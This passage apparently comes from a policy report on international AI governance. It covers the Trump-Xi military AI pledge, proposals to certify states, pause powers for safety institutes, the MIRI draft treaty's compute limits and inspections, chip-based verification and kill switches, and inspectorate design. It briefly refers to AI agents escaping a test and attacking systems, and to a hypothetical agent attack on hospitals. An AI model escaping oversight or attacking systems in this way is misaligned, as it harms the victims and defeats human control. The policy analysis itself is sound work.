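The main result the American side announced was an agreement on military AI. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him speaking first of "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, of "major military actions", which are very different commitments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control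 of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides honour it, it would not apply to a private developer's agents that escape from a test.

Rivalry over chips may also slow the work. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions could strain relations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but suggested the two governments could begin by exchanging technical information without revealing secrets.

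Even a well-staffed channel would depend on how quickly the developers at each end report incidents. In July the US government could not have warned anyone that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI had worked it out and told officials. Unless each government also requires its own developers to report such incidents within hours, its first alert may arrive after the victim has read about the attack in the news.

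## Proposals for an international AI body: whom each would command

The channel between Washington and Beijing has no means of enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Researchers have designed international bodies that would go further. The designs differ mainly in whom or what the body would deal with: governments, national institutes, data-centre operators or the chips themselves.

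### What governments and scientists have asked for

In September 2026 a group of governments called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with the help of a global oversight body. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* counts 20 countries and the European Union among the signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc's report counts 21 countries. The United States, China and India did not sign. A body without the United States and China could not rely on the governments that have legal power over most frontier developers, but its members would still control access to some large markets.

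The United States opposes creating such a body. At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. His objection is strongest against a council that could stop American training runs, and weaker against a scheme in which American officials would still give every order to American companies.

Scientists have called for firmer rules than governments have proposed. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross and a way to enforce them. Governments show no sign of meeting that deadline. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, joined thousands of others in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people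 at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Neither appeal specified who would inspect a developer or order it to stop.

According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the UN has discussed AI since 2013, when an expert raised the question of autonomous weapons in a report to its Human Rights Council. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, and neither can bind a government.

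If states negotiate an AI body by consensus, it will probably get only the powers that its least willing member accepts. Talks on autonomous weapons, which needed everyone's agreement, have moved slowly. When more than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that the countries settled for two more years of work on proposals that could turn out to be optional. The Indian Express adds the example of cyber security, where a UN group first met in 2004 and in 2015 produced 11 norms that are still voluntary.

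### Certifying governments and closing markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. The organization would check whether each state's regulator applied agreed minimum standards to the developers under its authority. Willing countries could start the scheme and use trade restrictions to press others to join. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

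National regulators would inspect companies and make them comply, and the organisation would inspect the regulators, so it would never need to give a developer an order. If a state failed inspection, the organisation would withhold that state's certificate, and customs officers in other countries would impose the penalty.

Each country is usually tempted to keep trading with a sanctioned state while others bear the cost of stopping, which weakens the sanctions. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the penalty would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

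The proposal borrows from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Countries normally have to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences, but only if those meet the standards. A bad audit therefore gives other governments grounds to keep a country's airlines out.

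In 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand's regulator licensed airlines. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

Countries can easily exclude an airline because it has to land abroad, but a developer can train a model at home, use it for its own research and sell nothing to the countries that object. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design a car part. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a company's riskiest work into a military programme.

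The size of the United States is a bigger obstacle. Thailand needed access to Japan more than Japan needed Thai flights. If the United States stayed uncertified, European governments would have to ban goods made with American AI, which by now would include much of what their own companies sell. They might well certify the United States on weak evidence to avoid that. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start and expand later. The signatories of September's joint statement could be that group, but they would have more influence over middle-sized countries that host data centres than over the United States.

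The design protects secrets better than an inspectorate like the IAEA would, because companies' secrets would stay with national regulators. Foreign inspectors might otherwise learn how a frontier model works. Trager and colleagues still warn that states might use the organisation's monitoring to get at a developer's technology. To discourage political abuse, they want a board that includes countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society groups.

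Certification is too slow to stop an attack by AI agents, but it could prepare governments for one. The organisation could refuse to certify a state unless its regulator had the legal power to halt a model and someone on duty at night who could use that power. In the hypothetical attack on hospitals, country A's government could then give a lawful order within the hour. The organisation could not make A willing to give that order, and the attack would be over before A lost its certificate.

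### National institutes that can pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give specialists the power to stop AI development. Developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold would face audits of the models, their information security and how they run the company. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

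No such institute has that power now. A treaty could give it to each institute or to the network as a whole. If each institute could stop only the developers in its own country, its order would bind them directly under national law. But American officials would then decide alone about nearly every leading American model, and they work for a government that wants its companies to win. If the network decided by vote, British and Japanese officials could help halt a training run in California. Congress would have to make that vote binding on American companies, which seems very unlikely after Kratsios's speech. A compromise might let the network demand a pause and require the national institute to order it or publish its reasons for refusing within a day.

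Specialists may also disagree about what counts as an unacceptable risk, as the US government and Anthropic did over the Fable 5 jailbreak. A network would need a rule for these disputes, such as letting any two institutes impose a 72-hour pause while the others examined the evidence.

In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues ask states to give up much less sovereignty. Crisis duties and triggers would be agreed in advance, but national officials would still give the orders to companies.

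A trigger based on a judgement, such as "a serious risk of losing control", lets officials act before anyone is hurt but is open to dispute. A factual trigger works faster but can miss an unfamiliar danger. It can also depend on facts that nobody has yet, such as whose agents broke into Hugging Face. A trigger based on the victim's report would avoid the wait for those facts.

Critics can reasonably worry that a government would use emergency powers against a company it disliked. That danger would be smaller if the powers expired automatically and a court quickly reviewed their use. Legislators can write both safeguards into the law before a crisis, when they are much more likely to draft them carefully than during one.

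### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed design, would place the United States and China in charge. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The draft, which MIRI's *Summary* dates to November 2025, has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, acknowledge that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

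The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. States would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. For comparison, DeepSeek used about three times the 10^24 limit to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, and the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP.

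Inspectors can check such limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little that the treaty forbids. Companies would still own their chips, though the owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger centres and use them remotely.

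The council's technical body, with a director-general and specialist staff, would run the monitoring. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a similar agency but a much larger council.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The United States and China at first | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
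| Approving a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Allowing a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Pausing a training run | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | The agency |
| Finding that a state has broken the treaty | Consensus | Majority |
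| Using force | Any member state, on credible evidence | The same |

**Who orders an inspection.** Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous and would not require an accusation. For a suspected secret site, any member state could request a challenge inspection, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The host state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, people and vehicles leaving the site could be searched, including private cars, which chemical weapons inspectors do not search. The host would also have to approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay.

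Because the council works by consensus, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory, while France and India could not. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues argue that a council of two reflects where power over AI lies and can change the rules quickly. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort with their intelligence agencies, and have inspectors in the other's data centres to approve medium-sized training runs. These measures would give both countries a good view of declared sites, but would help less if one detected a secret site that the other refused to open.

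The majority rule in the related draft removes the veto, but it is hard to find a reason for either power to accept it.

The technical body could order a pause if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour in a model. If it could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the chips would have to be turned off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. By contrast, when the IAEA cannot verify something, it can only report the state.

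The company's own staff would still turn them off. The treaty binds states, which would have to pass laws to make companies obey. The commentary cites the American act on chemical weapons as a precedent. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could lower the training limits immediately for 30 days. After *NRDC v. EPA*, an American court might treat such a change as a political commitment that American companies did not have to follow.

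The draft also contains a contradiction that negotiators would have to settle. Its text requires written approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so an inspector could stop a run by not responding, but the commentary says these runs need only be reported.

A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

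However, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take protective action alone, without waiting for the council, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft allows this only as a last resort. It forbids annexation and regime change, and requires the attacker to announce what it is targeting and when it will stop.

This part is the most open to abuse. In 2003 the governments that invaded Iraq treated missing records as evidence of hidden weapons, and a future government could make the same mistake about missing chips. The council would review each action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on it could block criticism. The legal basis is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. Scher and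 colleagues answer that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty contains, and that clear rules deter violators and restrain attackers. That is a fair argument for writing limits down, but it does not help against the United States or China, because bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war.

A state could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so other states would again depend on sanctions or force.

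Secrecy is a problem mainly for members other than the United States and China, because the technical body would pass everything it learned to those two countries unfiltered. A French developer, for example, would be giving data about its work to the governments of its two strongest competitors. The draft offers some protection by barring inspectors from removing data from a training site and by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at the most sensitive sites.

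The limits would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, work that takes 16 H100s two years would take the same chips eight months if it started a year later. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, including publishing and teaching it. In the United States, such a ban would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, and the commentary acknowledges that courts never settled whether a similar law on nuclear secrets was valid. Scher and colleagues regret the ban but argue that limits on computing would fail without it.

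The draft would do little for the hospitals in country B. It targets the training of new models and lets companies keep running existing ones, which the attacking agents would be using. Inspectors at a monitored data centre might help to trace the agents, but B would still have to ask the government of A to stop them.

### Limits built into chips

Some designers hope to replace part of this with chips that would block uses a treaty forbids. Two kinds of chip have been proposed, with very different political consequences.

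A chip that only verifies keeps a trustworthy record of its own use. For example, it could sign a statement that it had taken part in a training run of a certain size. Cryptography would prevent forgery, and the statement would not reveal the model or the data. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes this as a possible step beyond collecting logs from data centres. Inspectors would read the record, and if it showed a breach, the chip would keep running while people decided what to do.

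An enforcing chip would have the rule built into it. For example, it might stop working unless it received a new digitally signed licence every month. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several governments would have to approve each renewal. A state that refused inspection would then lose the use of its chips unless the other governments agreed to keep them running. The chips would stop without an official ordering a shutdown or an engineer carrying it out.

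The draft would also let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing models to run. This works less well against reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to run the model and see what it does.

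If the United States and China shared the keys to the licences, they could switch off data centres in any other member state. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries might also install kill switches in each other's clusters to deter withdrawal. An American president could then shut down AI services in Chinese hospitals during a dispute over Taiwan, and China could do the same to American hospitals. Anyone who stole the keys could do it too. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops would make abuse harder, but it would bring back the veto that automatic enforcement was supposed to avoid.

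China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. An agreement would probably need chips that both countries' engineers could examine before anyone installed them.

The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. They think engineers could then adapt existing chips in another year or two, if governments had kept track of the chips. Until then, owners could avoid software controls by not installing the update, so inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to be off.

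Verification chips are a better place to start than enforcement chips. If a verification chip fails, inspectors lose some information, while a faulty enforcement chip could cut off a hospital. Even a perfect enforcement chip would apply only the rules its makers had thought of. It could count calculations but could not easily tell an agent attacking a bank from one testing the bank's security at its owner's request.

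### Whom should the inspectors work for?

Most of these designs need human inspectors, at least at first, and past treaties have recruited them in different ways. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

The parties to a treaty may inspect each other, create a new organisation to do it, or use the staff of an existing one. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. For thirteen years, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent of cases in these two-state treaties, compared with 47.4 per cent in treaties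 with more members.

Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors. But all ten clauses that forbade interference with a rival's satellites and other intelligence systems, and all seven bans on concealment, came from treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend writing such protection into an AI treaty with many members, which would be new.

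They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs an inspectorate of its own. Data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services would provide continuous monitoring, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* used the same data, though it counted 31 agreements instead of 33. It recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements and building an international inspectorate over the longer term.

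The database doesn't show which is right, because it records what negotiators agreed, not whether inspectors caught anyone cheating. Two superpowers may have inspected each other because neither trusted a third party, not because that method worked better. The findings of Andersson Sundén and colleagues are also preliminary, since they did their analysis at a two-day event in April 2026.

The MIRI draft seems unusual in aiming for worldwide membership while relying on American and Chinese inspectors for its most important approvals, as a treaty between two states would. The two governments might trust this arrangement more than an international staff, but other countries would have to trust both governments.

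### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by the law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The simple example in the table shows what that depends on. The numbers are only illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the first in each pair is the American result.

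| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by holding back if China holds back, because it gets 3 instead of 2, and by racing if China races. Both outcomes are stable, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is more than an even chance that China will. Inspection can raise its confidence that China will hold back.

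If racing alone is worth 4, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, then in a single round each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Someone who believes that superintelligence would escape its makers' control will favour the lower number, since winning would be a disaster for the winner too. Many officials in both capitals appear to favour the higher one. Repeated dealings or a reliable penalty could still make restraint worthwhile, but the penalty would have to be large enough to hurt a great power.

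In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors and others can verify. Audits would settle who may inspect a company, but if an auditor found a forbidden training run in Texas, an American official would still have to order the company to stop it.

*Proving the Negative* considers a more modest agreement, which would forbid any large training run that a country had not declared in advance and opened to monitoring, but would not cap AI development. Each extra verification measure that reassures one side may reveal something valuable about the other's AI. If the inspected state hides more to protect itself, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand still more inspection. Managed access, which lets chemical companies cover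 their secrets, reduces this problem but does not remove it. A country that led in AI and expected to stay ahead would also have little reason to give its rival any warning.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The early steps include hotlines between officials of the two governments, which have since agreed on one.

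A first AI treaty might resemble the nuclear test ban of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspectors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. An early AI treaty might likewise cover the huge data centres that satellites can find, but not small clusters or what developers do with models they have already trained.
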